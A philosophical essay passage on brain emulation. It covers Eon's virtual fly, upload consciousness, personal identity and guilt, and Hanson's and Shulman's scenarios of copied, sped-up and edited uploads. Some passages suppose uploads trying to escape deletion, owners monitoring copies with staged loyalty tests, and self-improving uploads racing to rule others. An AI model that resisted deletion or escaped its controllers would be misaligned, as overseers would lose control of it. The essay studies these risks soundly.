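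That reviewer also asked how anyone would have known the model was bad if it had contained a fly's brain and reasonable connections to the senses. Watching it walk would not have helped, because Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly that walks and flies very realistically under the control of a trained network alone.

The worm experiment doesn't refute everything about Eon's fly. In Brunton and colleagues' model, a trained network could learn to make use of almost any neural activity, whereas in Eon's, a few fixed neurons switch ready-made behaviours on and off, and the route from sugar to MN9 does depend on the fly's wiring. With a shuffled brain, Eon's fly might still walk well, but it probably wouldn't eat the banana when it got there.

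Brunton and colleagues think virtual animals can be useful if their makers connect the right neurons to the right muscles and senses, and use the model to make predictions that laboratories can check. The prediction about salt-taste neurons is a good example, although it came from the brain model before the model had a body.

A newer map of the fly's brain and nerve cord together may help with the connections. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports on this connectome, which appeared in Nature in June 2026. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* found that the neurons that drive muscles and organs are influenced mainly by sensory neurons in the same part of the body. Brain regions for learning and navigation supervise these local loops. The missing nerve cord therefore looks like a serious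 omission, because much of what controls a fly is outside its brain.

### Tests for a real emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a *simulation*, which only has to match a system's outputs, from an *emulation*, which produces them by the same internal causes at a chosen level of detail. By this standard, a language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent something, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there wasn't one.

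Carboncopies therefore wants researchers to check whether the copy's neurons fire in the same patterns and rhythms as a living fly's, including when the fly is idle. One possible test uses the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons whose activity tracks the direction the fly is facing. The table compares Eon's published evidence with what a convincing upload would need.

| What an upload would have to show | What Eon's fly has |
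|---|---|
| It behaves like a fly in situations its makers didn't plan for | A few behaviours in a simple arena |
| Its internal activity matches a living fly's | Checks on feeding and grooming circuits, in the model without a body |
| It fails when given the wrong brain | A shuffling test of the sugar response, also without a body |
| It responds differently when hungry, full or alarmed | Nothing yet |
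| It learns | Nothing yet |
| It has the habits and memories of one particular fly | Nothing yet |

The last requirement separates copying an individual from modelling a species. Even genetically identical flies have lasting quirks, such as a tendency to turn left. Researchers could record a fly's habits before killing it to scan its brain, then see whether the copy turned the same way. This would be a modest test, but a generic model would pass it only by chance.

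### What the virtual fly kept from the real one

The virtual fly is artificial by Himma's test and, like a living fly, isn't a moral agent. It is more interesting as evidence about where goals come from. Engineers had to choose a goal for the neurons on a chip, but nobody at Eon had to decide that the brain model should respond to sugar by feeding, or that bitterness should stop it. Both responses came from the brain's wiring and some assumptions about its chemistry, so copying a brain's structure can preserve some of what the animal seeks and avoids.

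The virtual fly's response to the banana is closer to a reflex than a desire. The fly has no hunger, so it would respond to its hundredth meal exactly as it did to its first.

Andregg says that nobody knows what the fly experiences, and that Eon is working on a richer environment for it in case it does experience something. This is a decent policy and requires little. But the model leaves out so much of how a fly's brain works that it is weak evidence of experience even for a functionalist, and someone who thinks consciousness depends on life would see no evidence at all. A more faithful emulation would make the question more pressing, because it might copy pain.

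### How far away a human brain is

Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually a human one, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The figures below, from Zanichelli and colleagues, indicate how large a step this is from a fruit fly. The storage estimates assume a scan detailed enough to trace every synapse.

| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
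|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the brain | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Brain volume (cubic millimetres) | 0.04 | 500 | 1 to 1.4 million |
| Largest volume scanned in that detail | Whole brain | 1 cubic millimetre (0.2%) | 1 cubic millimetre (0.00007%) |
| Storage for a whole brain (terabytes) | 80 | 1 million | 2 to 2.8 billion |

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. Surgeons removed the human sample during an operation for epilepsy. Experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected, and the first release included only 104 fully corrected cells out of about 16,000. At that rate, correcting every neuron in a human brain would take 150 million people a year of full-time work.

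Rapidly improving software has cut important tracing errors by a factor of ten or more, which should greatly reduce the cost of correcting them. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust put this cost at $7–21 billion for one mouse brain, as Schons recounts in *Building Brains on a Computer*. But in the same estimate, collecting the images alone would take 20 electron microscopes about five years, so a faithful mouse emulation within two years looks very unlikely.

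Computing power is less of an obstacle than one might expect. Researchers have already simulated 86 billion simple neurons on a cluster of graphics chips. The simulation wasn't a copy of anyone's brain, because nobody has a map of how those neurons should connect.

Even a perfect map would leave out molecular details that affect how strongly one neuron influences another, such as which receptors a synapse has. Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but very little about their molecules. These details matter even in the worm, which has only about 300 neurons. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, and volunteers have been trying to simulate the whole animal since 2011, but their model still can't reproduce its full range of behaviour. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides. When researchers stimulated its neurons one by one and recorded the others, signals often didn't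 travel as the wiring predicted, because some of them spread outside the synapses.

In small animals, scientists can fill such gaps by recording and stimulating living neurons, though they have yet to record more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. No foreseeable technology could record a whole mouse brain this way. In humans, electrodes reach only hundreds of cells at a time, and researchers can't switch chosen neurons on and off as they do in flies. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure and molecules determine what it does, then apply those rules to brains too large to record.

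Nobody knows how long this will take. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that a faithful emulation of a fly-sized brain is increasingly plausible, perhaps within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* predicts that a human one will take a few decades. Faster AI research could shorten both timelines, but researchers would still need to make the measurements.

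Learning may be the hardest thing to copy. A scan of a dead brain captures its connections at one moment, but not the rules by which experience changes them. Eon's fly has no such rules, so it can't form long-term memories. A human copy with the same gap might remember its wedding, if the wiring preserved that memory, but not a conversation about the wedding from the day before.

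## An uploaded human mind as a moral agent

Suppose engineers work out how the brain learns and overcome the other obstacles to emulating one. They scan the brain of Nora, a 45-year-old bookkeeper, without harming her, and run the emulation on a computer connected to a robot body. The upload remembers Nora's childhood, dislikes her boss and believes that nobody should lie to children. It is more likely to have human morality than a chatbot or a robot dog, because its morality came from a human. Whether it is a full ethical agent depends largely on whether it is conscious. Its guilt for anything Nora did depends on whether it is the same person as Nora.

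### Whether "artificial" fits

The upload seems to be artificial by Himma's test, but its engineers didn't design its character. A chatbot's developers decide which answers to reward, whereas Nora's engineers only tried to copy a mind without making mistakes.

A deeper difficulty is that the test is about origins, so one can't apply it without knowing whether the upload is the original person. If a person can survive uploading, the agent in the computer might have been born 45 years ago, and the engineers only gave her a new substrate. If the upload is a new person, the engineers created that person. The hardware and the program are artificial in both cases, but the agent is artificial only in the second.

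### Chalmers's case for a conscious upload

The best-known argument that an upload could be conscious is in *Mind Uploading* (2014), by the philosopher David Chalmers. It appeared in Blackford and Broderick's collection *Intelligence Unbound*, which also contains replies from critics.

Chalmers begins by arguing that we should assume by default that both a computer and a lump of neurons can be conscious. Nobody knows how either could be, and we know of no principled difference that would let only one of them be conscious.

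The main argument concerns a *functional isomorph* of a brain. For every neuron, the isomorph has a computational element that gives the same output for the same input, and it also copies any other parts of the brain that matter. Chalmers imagines engineers turning a brain into its isomorph one small piece at a time. The person's behaviour never changes, so there are three things that could happen to their consciousness:

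- **It vanishes suddenly.** Then replacing one neuron, or even part of one, could turn a rich inner life into nothing, which seems extremely unlikely.
- **It fades.** Halfway through, the person might see only in black and white while sincerely praising the colours of a sunset. They would function normally and yet be badly wrong about their own experience.
- **It stays.** Chalmers thinks this is by far the most plausible option.

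Chalmers concludes that consciousness is probably an *organizational invariant*, meaning that any two systems with the same pattern of causes and effects have the same conscious states. Consciousness would then be like addition, which a simulated calculator really performs, and unlike rain, which a simulation only represents.

One could object to the second step because people can be badly mistaken about their own experience. A few patients with brain damage, for example, insist that they can see when they are blind. The comparison is not very close, because those patients walk into furniture, while the person in Chalmers's example does everything as well as before. A more serious weakness is that the argument assumes functional isomorphs are possible. Chalmers acknowledges this, and notes that they would be impossible if some of what neurons do can't be computed.

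### Why a simulated brain might not have a mind

Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher of science, replied in the same collection with a chapter also called *Mind uploading* (2014). He had put the central worry more memorably in an earlier conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, which *Consciousness is not like photosynthesis* (2013) quotes. He argued that scientists understand photosynthesis very well and can simulate its chemical reactions in a computer, but will never get sugar out of the simulation.

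John Danaher, writing for IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), reconstructs part of Pigliucci's reply to Chalmers in roughly these steps:

1. People can make a conscious upload only if they know how to build a functional isomorph of a brain.
2. They don't know what that would take.
3. So conscious uploads aren't possible.

Taken literally, this shows only that nobody can make a conscious upload yet. Aeroplanes were possible in 1800, even though nobody knew how to build one. The point about sugar is better, because it gives a reason to doubt that a perfect simulation would be an isomorph at all. Someone who modelled every neuron might have a very good description of a brain that still couldn't replace one.

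But the comparison with a simulated leaf, which makes no sugar, assumes that consciousness is something the brain makes in the same way. The obvious products of a brain are signals to muscles and glands, and a computer connected to a robot body can supply the first kind and perhaps imitate the second. If consciousness is a further product, as sugar is, the upload lacks it, but the upload may have it if consciousness consists in how the signals affect one another. Several things a moral agent produces are also unlike sugar, because an upload can really produce them. For example, if Nora's upload works out that a customer is owed a refund and sends it, the customer receives real money.

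Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher at the University of Missouri–St. Louis, makes a more detailed objection in a chapter of Clowes, Gärtner and Hipólito's *The Mind-Technology Problem* (2021). One digital computer can simulate another exactly, which is why an old video game can play just as it used to on a modern laptop. But Piccinini argues that brains are not wholly digital, so a computer has to simulate a brain as it simulates the weather, by solving equations that approximately describe one state after another. Such a simulation represents the brain's computations without carrying them out.

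Piccinini also distinguishes functions that require a particular kind of physical material from those that don't. Blending requires something soft enough to blend, whereas the same message can be sent as sound, radio waves or ink. If consciousness is a function, our view of uploads should depend on which kind it resembles.

| What consciousness is | Whether a simulated brain would have it, according to Piccinini |
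|---|---|
| Pure computation, which like a message can use any suitable medium | Only if the computer really reproduced the brain's computations, probably on hardware wired like neural circuits |
| A function that needs a particular physical medium, like blending | No |
| A matter of the brain's physical qualities, and not only of what they do | No |
| Something nonphysical with no physical effects | Only if it arises from computation, and then only on suitable hardware |

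Piccinini knows of no good reason to believe the first view and suspects that many people hold it because they confuse it with functionalism in general. The view in the second row is also a form of functionalism, but it doesn't support the claim that an upload would be conscious. Piccinini tentatively concludes that a brain simulation built on anything like current digital technology is unlikely to be conscious.

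Chalmers and Piccinini disagree less than this suggests. Piccinini accepts that a device that did everything a brain does would probably be conscious. But he doubts that digital parts could do everything, or that a program on an ordinary computer amounts to a collection of such parts. In Chalmers's story, each artificial neuron exchanges real signals with its neighbours. In an ordinary computer, a neuron is a few numbers in memory that a processor updates in turn. The main question is whether the brain's pattern of causes and effects still exists among those numbers. Engineers could partly avoid this question by building a chip with a separate physical unit for every neuron. Such a chip would meet Piccinini's demand in the first row of the table, but not his demands in the second and third.

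An upload would have a better claim to consciousness than a language model does, because it would copy the organization of something we know is conscious. The claim still isn't secure, and a biological naturalist such as Seth would reject it for any upload that ran on conventional hardware.

### Whether the upload is a full ethical agent

Hakli and Mäkelä sort the capacities that people usually expect of a moral agent into six groups: intentionality, rational action, sentience, autonomy, normative understanding, and sociality and personhood. If the emulation is faithful, Nora's upload will behave as if it has all of them. It can deliberate, question its own values and recognise that it owes someone an apology. It will even have weakness of will, so it might resolve to be patient with colleagues and then snap at one. Hakli and Mäkelä remark that nobody may have an interest in building this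 weakness into a robot.

The upload's stated reasons for its decisions would also be better evidence of why it made them than a chatbot's would be. The upload would produce its reasons through the same internal steps as Nora, so they would be about as trustworthy as hers. People often make up their reasons afterwards, and so would the upload.

Sentience is the condition in doubt. If the upload is conscious, it meets Firt's and Himma's conditions as fully as Nora does. If it isn't, Himma would deny that it is a moral agent, but it could still be one under Semler's argument.

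A conscious upload would be a moral patient too. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* lists capacities that various philosophers have thought necessary for full moral status, including willing, planning for the future, self-awareness, caring about things and taking part in communal relationships. The upload would have the same capacities as the woman it came from, so deleting it without its consent could be as serious as killing her.

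### Which roots of human morality the upload inherits

Firt's premise is that human morality depends on other things besides the right capacities and training. An uploaded human has most of those things, so it is a good test of the premise.

The upload copies Nora's evolved brain, though it did not itself evolve. If Nora puts her own children ahead of strangers, the upload will do the same. If Dale and Saad's debunking arguments give Nora a reason to distrust some of her values, the upload has the same reason to distrust its copies of them.

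The upload gets its brain structure most directly, since an emulation has to reproduce it. Even the simulated fruit fly kept some of a real fly's preferences by reproducing that structure.

*Emotion.* An upload inherits only part of emotion from the brain's wiring. Fear also involves a pounding heart and stress hormones from glands near the kidneys, which a brain scan doesn't include. Piccinini describes work by the neuroscientist Eve Marder and colleagues on 30 neurons that control part of a crustacean's stomach. The wiring is well known, yet the circuit can behave very differently and do different jobs depending on which chemicals reach it. If chemistry matters that much in 30 neurons, an upload with Nora's wiring and the wrong chemistry might be a very different person. It might hear a child scream, know that it ought to be alarmed, and feel only mild interest. Or it might lose its temper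 and never calm down, because nobody had programmed the simulated adrenaline to wear off.

Engineers could correct this by emulating a body as well. Chalmers imagines uploads with artificial or virtual eyes, ears and limbs, but the glands and the gut may matter more for moral purposes than the limbs. How human the upload's emotions are would depend on how many of these internal organs the engineers included.

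The upload inherits Nora's culture through her memories, so from its first day it knows which jokes are cruel and how long to mourn a parent. But culture also requires other people. Hakli and Mäkelä's list of capacities includes reciprocity and recognition, which nobody can have alone. If Nora's husband refuses to speak to the upload and her employer classifies it as equipment, its social life will soon be very different from hers.

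So the third step of Firt's argument gives little reason to expect a faithful upload to start with an alien morality. His more modest point, that nothing guarantees a human morality, still applies to what happens later. An agent that never eats, falls ill or grows old may gradually stop caring about some things it valued as a human. Most people who emigrate in middle age keep most of their values, but they usually still live among people with the same bodily needs, and an upload might not.

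*3. Uploading*, a post on an online forum, warns that uploads would inherit human moral failings. A cruel man's upload would be cruel too, and it would know very well what hurts people.

### Values that nobody installed

Hakli and Mäkelä's objection, that other agents engineered a robot's values, doesn't apply to an upload that nobody has edited. The engineers who scanned Nora chose none of her values and probably don't know what most of them are.

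If the upload is Nora, its values have her history, including her parents' rules and her quarrels with them. Moving to a computer did not brainwash her, so her case differs from that of Beth, the philosopher whose dean secretly replaced her values.

If the upload is somebody new, it is more like the agent in Mele's other story, whom a devil creates with its values already in place. But the upload differs from that agent in two important ways. It has each value because of how Nora lived and what she thought about, not because its maker wanted an agent with that value. It can also get rid of any value that Nora could. If Nora could stop being a snob by the age of 50, so could her upload. What Mele calls compelled values are therefore no better an excuse for the upload than for Nora.

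The new agent never did the reflecting that produced its values, but whether it can reconsider them later matters more. The same is true of a child who adopts her grandmother's hard-won pacifism.

This reply requires the emulation to be able to learn. An upload with the same gap as Eon's fly could not form lasting memories, so it might accept an argument and forget it within hours. Its values would be stuck because of the engineers' omission, and Hakli and Mäkelä's objection would apply again, even though nobody had meant to install anything.

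### Whether the person survives

Two things can be exactly alike without being the same thing. Chalmers gives the example of a twin identical to you down to the last molecule. The twin would have the same kind of conscious states as you, but if someone killed you, the twin's survival would not be much comfort. So even if the upload is conscious in just the way Nora is, it may not be Nora.

When the original survives the scan, most people would say that the upload is somebody else. Chalmers calls the original BioDave and the upload DigiDave, and finds it natural to think that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave's brain could turn DigiDave into Dave. This is a good argument that destructive uploading is death. Chalmers also gives an opposing argument, which starts from gradual replacement.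 He leans towards optimism about survival, but would hesitate before a destructive scan.

Philosophers in general are just as divided. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 philosophers about a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. About 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31% that the traveller dies. Those who thought personal identity depends on psychology favoured survival by 67% to 22%, while those who thought it depends on biology favoured death by 70% to 12%.

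Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider are pessimistic about whether a person could survive uploading. In their chapter of the collection edited by Clowes and colleagues, they argue that a person is a concrete particular, like a specific chair, and not a pattern that can exist in many places, like a novel. They imagine that a machine in Siena scans and destroys Fernando's brain, and that a computer in Washington then runs the upload. Information about Fernando crossed the Atlantic, but that information isn't Fernando. If he survived, he would have got from Italy to America without passing through anywhere in between, which Corabi and Schneider say ordinary large objects never do.

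Chalmers has offered Yale University as a counterexample to the claim that large objects never jump from one place to another, because it moved between two Connecticut towns without travelling continuously along the road. Corabi and Schneider reply that a university, unlike a human being, is a conventional object, which continues to exist partly because people agree that it does. This seems right about Yale, but the fact that large objects have never jumped is fairly weak evidence about uploading, since nobody has ever uploaded one. Their argument depends more on the claim that people are particulars, which an optimist about uploading would deny.

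Corabi and Schneider also consider people who keep their notes, plans and memories on phones and distant servers. If those devices are already part of someone's mind, that mind is spread over several places, and moving the rest of it may seem a smaller step. But even if the devices are part of the mind, the brain is more important, because people can live without a phone but losing a brain has so far always been fatal.

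Piccinini reaches the same conclusion as Corabi and Schneider using a rule called Survival Solitude, which holds that a mind can survive a process only if that process could leave at most one survivor. If a photocopier shreds the original and prints one copy, the copy still isn't the original, because the machine could have printed ten, and none would have had a better claim to be the original than the others. Brain simulation could also produce several copies, so under this rule a mind can't survive it.

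The obvious challenge to the rule is *fission*, in which one person becomes two. Philosophers often imagine surgeons putting the two halves of a brain into different bodies. Piccinini answers that each half would continue only half of the original mind, and that an upload doesn't contain even half of the original brain. That may be true of real brains, but it doesn't address what to say if both successors were complete, which is the question the example is meant to raise.

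In *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, Wang Huaping, a philosopher at Sun Yat-sen University, argues that consciousness depends on energy-using processes in one particular physical system, so copying a structure cannot move it. Wang then poses a dilemma: if an upload isn't conscious, there is no point in continuing as one, and if it is, the consciousness belongs to "it" and not to "me". This argument undermines the hope of living forever through uploading, but not the upload's moral agency. A conscious upload could still keep promises and deserve blame, though it couldn't inherit blame from someone else.

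### A theft before the scan

Suppose Nora steals £40,000 on Monday from a charity whose accounts she keeps, and a laboratory scans her brain on Tuesday. The upload wakes up on Wednesday, remembers the theft and feels guilty about it. The police arrive on Friday. Nora had also borrowed £2,000 from her brother and promised to give a speech at his wedding.

On a *bodily* view, a person continues only as long as her brain or living body does. Nora has the body that committed the crime, so she alone is guilty. The upload has vivid memories of a crime it didn't commit, so its remorse is mistaken. If the scan had killed Nora, nobody would be left to punish.

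On a *psychological-continuity* view, a person continues through memories, intentions and character that develop from earlier ones in the right way. Both the woman and the upload have this connection to Monday's thief. But they can't both be identical to her, because then they would be identical to each other, and one is in a police cell while the other is in a laboratory.

Defenders of the view commonly reply in one of two ways. Some say that continuity preserves identity only when it doesn't branch. Strictly speaking, neither the woman nor the upload would then be Nora, and a thief could escape guilt by having herself copied, which no court would or should accept. Others adopt the *closest-continuer* theory, on which Nora survives as whoever is most closely related to her. That is the woman, so the upload is innocent, but exactly the same upload would have been guilty if the woman had died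 during the scan. Chalmers notes that many people dislike making identity depend on such outside facts, and the objection is stronger when a prison sentence depends on them.

Derek Parfit held that once we know everything about the two bodies, and how each one's memories and character developed from Nora's, there is *no further fact* about which of them is really her. As Chalmers explains, Parfit thought that after fission the original person is not identical to either successor, but has a special relation to both, and that this relation is what matters in survival. Parfit's claim is about survival, so we can apply it to the theft only by assuming that guilt follows the same relation. If it does, both successors are guilty.

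| View | Theft | £2,000 debt | Wedding speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily | The woman is guilty | The woman owes it | The woman must give it |
| Psychological, no branching allowed | Neither is guilty | Neither owes it | Neither has to give it |
| Psychological, closest continuer | The woman, or the upload if she had died in the scan | The same | The same |
| No further fact, with guilt and obligations following Parfit's relation | Both are guilty | Both are liable, but the brother can collect only once | Both must see that one of them gives it |

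The last row seems the most sensible for a case with two successors, but it applies differently to guilt, debts and promises. Copying the debtor doesn't increase the debt, so the woman and the upload owe the brother £2,000 between them, and he has no complaint once either pays. Guilt can't be divided in this way, since two burglars who plan a job together don't each deserve half the blame. Yet if the woman and the upload each serve four years in prison, the state will have imposed eight years for one person's crime. Someone who thinks punishment should protect the public may accept this, because both have the character of a person who steals from charities, but those who think it should match what the offender did have more reason to object.

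Whether the woman or the upload can keep a promise for both of them depends on what the other person wanted. Nora's brother may be happy with a speech from either of them, or he may want his actual sister and not a robot. If Nora had promised her husband to be faithful, it would be odd for the upload to think it was free to start dating because the woman was keeping the promise for both of them.

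Courts could settle some of this without deciding who is Nora. Creditors can usually claim against what a dead person leaves behind. If a destructive scan killed Nora and her upload took over her flat, it could take on her debts too, even on the bodily view, but nobody can inherit guilt this way. *3. Uploading* proposes that an original and her copies should share one vote and one set of rights. Sharing is reasonable for votes and would also work for savings, but each of them should have the full right not to be tortured.

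### Who answers for what the upload does next

If the upload is a full agent, it is responsible for what it does after it wakes up, whichever view of identity is correct. If it moves the stolen money to a safer account on Wednesday night, it commits a crime of its own. Even if it leaves the money alone, it remembers where the money is and should tell the charity, just as an innocent person with that knowledge should.

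Nora generally isn't to blame for what the upload does after the scan, just as she wouldn't be to blame for a twin's conduct. But she would be to blame if she had herself scanned so that the upload could finish the fraud while she had an alibi. She would then be like someone who recruits an accomplice whose character they know unusually well.

The laboratory would answer for faults in the emulation. If it badly copied the brain regions that restrain impulses, or simulated adrenaline that never wore off, and the upload hit someone, a court could treat the fault much like a brain injury and ask whether the engineers should have noticed it. Whoever controls the computer may also share the blame for what the upload does under threat. An upload whose owner had threatened to delete it could have as good an excuse as a person who robs a bank because someone is holding a gun to her head.

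## Copying, speeding up and editing uploaded minds

Nora's upload may have Nora's morality, but it is also a computer file. Whoever controls the computer can copy it, run it faster than a brain, and rewrite parts of it. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson uses standard theories to predict how a society of such minds would work. He expects uploads, which he calls "ems", to take over most jobs and reject many values that people now cherish. Since each upload would start as a faithful copy of a human being, this rejection would require either that uploads' values change later or that some people's values spread at the expense of others'.

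### A thousand workers with one character

An employer who has trained one upload can make a thousand trained workers by copying it. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson predicts that most uploads will be copies of the best few hundred humans, and that many will be "spurs", which work for a few hours and then end or retire.

Copying can therefore change the morality of a workforce without altering any worker's mind. Suppose half the uploaded bookkeepers in a country are copies of Ruth, who reports every loss, and half are copies of Victor, who hides a loss if the boss asks. Employers make slightly more money with Victor, so the ratio of Victors to Ruths grows by 5% a month. After five years there are almost 19 Victors for every Ruth. Bookkeeping has become more corrupt, although no copy of Ruth has become less honest and perhaps no employer intended the change.

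Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a way to get still more work out of copies:

1. The owner saves the upload's state regularly and finds the moment when it was most productive.
2. When a short job comes in, the owner starts a copy from that moment.
3. When the copy finishes, the owner deletes it and uses the computer for another fresh copy.

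These workers are never tired, bored or asleep, and Shulman thinks the method might multiply output severalfold for jobs that take less than an hour. It also requires deleting an enormous number of copies, and an upload that cared about its own survival would try to escape. Shulman therefore expects competition to favour *superorganisms*, groups of related uploads whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. If wages fell until they barely covered the cost of computing, even a modest advantage would let such a group outbid other uploads for the hardware that all uploads need to exist.

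Some people might accept deletion without any change to their values. Someone who agrees with Parfit that psychological continuity is what matters might think being replaced by last night's copy is no worse than forgetting a party. A soldier who would die for her country once might do it a million times if other copies could carry on her life's work. Even a selfish upload has a reason to make its copies less selfish. An upload that creates two copies and cares equally about both will usually get more of what it wants if the copies care equally about each other.

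An owner could also check a copy's loyalty by staging temptations and monitoring its software, then replace it with a fresh copy of the same saved state before its values drifted. This would keep the workforce's morality stable, but it would also prevent moral growth. Suppose an uploaded bookkeeper discovers on Thursday that her employer is cheating pensioners and plans to tell the police the next day. If the company replaces her that night with the copy saved on Monday, the replacement will not remember the fraud or the decision to report it.

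Restoring an earlier copy also erases the memories and other changes the upload has gained since that copy was made. Losing an afternoon is about as much of a loss as a patient forgetting the hours around an operation, but losing twenty years can mean losing friendships, skills and perhaps a better character.

Shulman's larger worry is that a ruler could staff an army or a police force with copies of one loyal person, perhaps with a copy watching each resident. This force could protect a liberal constitution or make a dictatorship permanent. Superorganisms might also be less afraid of war. Self-interested citizens would probably refuse to launch a first strike that would win but bring retaliation that killed 90% of them, whereas a superorganism could replace its dead members from saved copies. Copying could also help keep the peace, since rival states could inspect each other using teams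 of copies whose loyalties were known and stable.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that sharing values has drawbacks too. Copies that spend years designing bridges or settling divorces will adapt to their work, and it may be impossible to merge what they have learned. Restoring one standard copy for every job would lose much of that skill. Hanson also thinks property and contracts can provide most of the same coordination. Before copying itself, an upload could agree that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its computing.

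Hanson is probably right that ordinary contracts would do much to coordinate copies, and that copies needn't form one giant organism. But people who would accept such contracts would have more copies than people who wouldn't. Even without superorganisms, there could eventually be very few uploads who thought it unjust to be deleted for running out of money.

### A century of experience in one year

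An upload that runs at 100 times human speed experiences 100 years in one calendar year. If Nora's husband visits its virtual home once a week, the upload experiences almost two years between visits. A sentence that takes him five seconds to say takes the upload over eight minutes to hear, unless it slows down for him. It would naturally spend most of its time with other fast minds and learn from them what counts as kind, rude or fair.

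Even slow changes would then add up quickly in calendar time. Suppose that in each year of experience, an upload has a 1% chance of permanently losing some commitment, such as its refusal to take bribes. The chance that it still has the commitment after *n* such years is 0.99ⁿ. The 1% is an invented figure, used here to illustrate how much speed matters.

| Speed relative to a human | Years lived per calendar year | Experienced time between weekly visits | Chance of keeping the commitment for one calendar year |
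|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 week | 99% |
| 5 | 5 | 5 weeks | 95% |
| 100 | 100 | About 2 years | 37% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | About 19 years | 0.004% |

This drift can happen without anyone intending it, but whoever sets the speed helps to cause it. An employer could also use speed deliberately. If a regulator inspected the company once a year, an upload running at 100 times human speed could experience a century of the employer's propaganda between inspections.

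The first uploads probably won't run this fast. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 forum post, estimates that they will run at one to five times human speed. A detailed simulation has to update its neurons for every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. At 100 times human speed, the chips would have a millionth of a second for each update, about as long as one signal takes to cross the network and return. Hanson's estimate of a typical speed, about 1,000 times human speed, is for a later society with much better hardware.

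Hardware would also limit copying. The post estimates that running one upload at human speed would take around 20,000 powerful H100 AI chips, or their equivalent, and cost about $40,000 an hour. A thousand copies would need 20 million chips, half of all the AI computing power it forecasts for the end of 2026. So a large workforce of fast uploads is realistic only if the cost of running each one falls dramatically.

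Small errors in the emulation could also change an upload's values. If its simulated neurons learn by slightly wrong rules, the upload may seem normal on its first day but eventually resemble someone who has taken a mind-altering drug for years. Engineers who tested it for only a week might miss this, and running it faster would make the change appear sooner.

### Editing what an upload wants

Shulman imagines owners altering the emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Most of these experiments would probably leave an upload impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive. The owner could then delete the damaged uploads and copy the improved ones.

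This could damage an upload's morality unintentionally. An employer might find a change that stopped Nora's upload from minding Sunday work, and discover only later that it had also weakened her attachment to her children. Competition makes the problem worse. If an edit raised output but risked insanity or altered values, uploads that refused it might not earn enough to keep running.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explores how unrestrained evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent organisations while gradually eliminating what makes them worth having. Shulman summarises the danger for uploads as the loss of happiness, conscious experience and humour. An upload could do accounting very well without a sense of humour, so the market would not protect that trait.

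Uploads might also edit themselves. Someone who wanted to be braver might remove too much fear and become reckless, and someone with a guilty secret might simply turn down the guilt. *3. Uploading*, by Roger Dearnaley, warns of a race in which uploads keep raising their own intelligence and the winner rules everyone else. Even an upload that did not want to change itself could feel forced to before a more ruthless rival did.

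Blame for what an edited upload does depends on who made the edit and whether the upload freely chose it. An employer who secretly rewrites an honest upload's values is doing what the dean did to Beth, and should be held responsible for any frauds the upload then commits. An upload that freely removes its own conscience is more like someone who gets drunk before driving. It can't excuse a later fraud by saying that it no longer felt guilty, because it chose to stop feeling guilt. If it had to accept the edit or stop running, much of the blame shifts to whoever gave it that choice.

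Someone who stole an uploaded mind could also edit it. According to *The Age of Em*, most uploads would fear theft of their minds, which could lead to slavery, torture or the exposure of their secrets. A stolen copy could run for years before the original found out.

### Whether uploads would be safer than other advanced AI

Some people hope that uploads could be a safer route to very capable AI than the methods companies use now. Bostrom, who wrote a roadmap for brain emulation with Anders Sandberg in 2008, helped to make this case. The main arguments are that uploads would start with human motives, which people have long experience of dealing with, and that their minds would be easier to understand than a wholly artificial one. If an uploaded official became jealous of a colleague, for example, other people would at least know what jealousy is and what it tends to lead to.

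In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) consider a related argument. Perhaps only a small proportion of the systems that could act intelligently would be safe for humans, and fitting a system to brain recordings and giving it a body might steer engineers towards that group. Mineault and colleagues admit that this assumption is difficult to evaluate.

They also doubt that copying people wholesale would be wise. Humans wage war, favour their own groups and fall for manipulation, and a simple copy of the brain would reproduce these weaknesses as well as the strengths. Copying an admirable person, such as Gandhi, wouldn't solve this, because the copy might turn out differently in different circumstances. They would rather find out how the brain produces useful abilities, such as cooperation and reliable perception, and build only those into AI.

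Dearnaley makes the same objection more forcefully. Having human desires is very different from caring about other people's desires, as Stalin showed. Ordinary people mostly behave well in societies with locks, courts and police, but an upload far cleverer than the police might not. Dearnaley therefore considers uploading more dangerous than AI, and thinks a society of self-improving uploads would need a trustworthy AI to enforce its laws. That makes uploads a poor substitute for working out how to build one.

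Our knowledge of human motives comes mainly from people who live at human speed, have only one life and can't rewrite themselves. The argument for trusting an upload is therefore strongest for a single unedited copy running at normal speed. But one such copy, even of a genius, wouldn't do much to protect humanity from dangerous AI. To help with that, an upload would probably need to be copied, sped up or enhanced, and each of these changes makes its human origin a weaker guarantee that it can be trusted. These changes would also give a great deal of power to the person who was scanned, or to whoever owned the scan.

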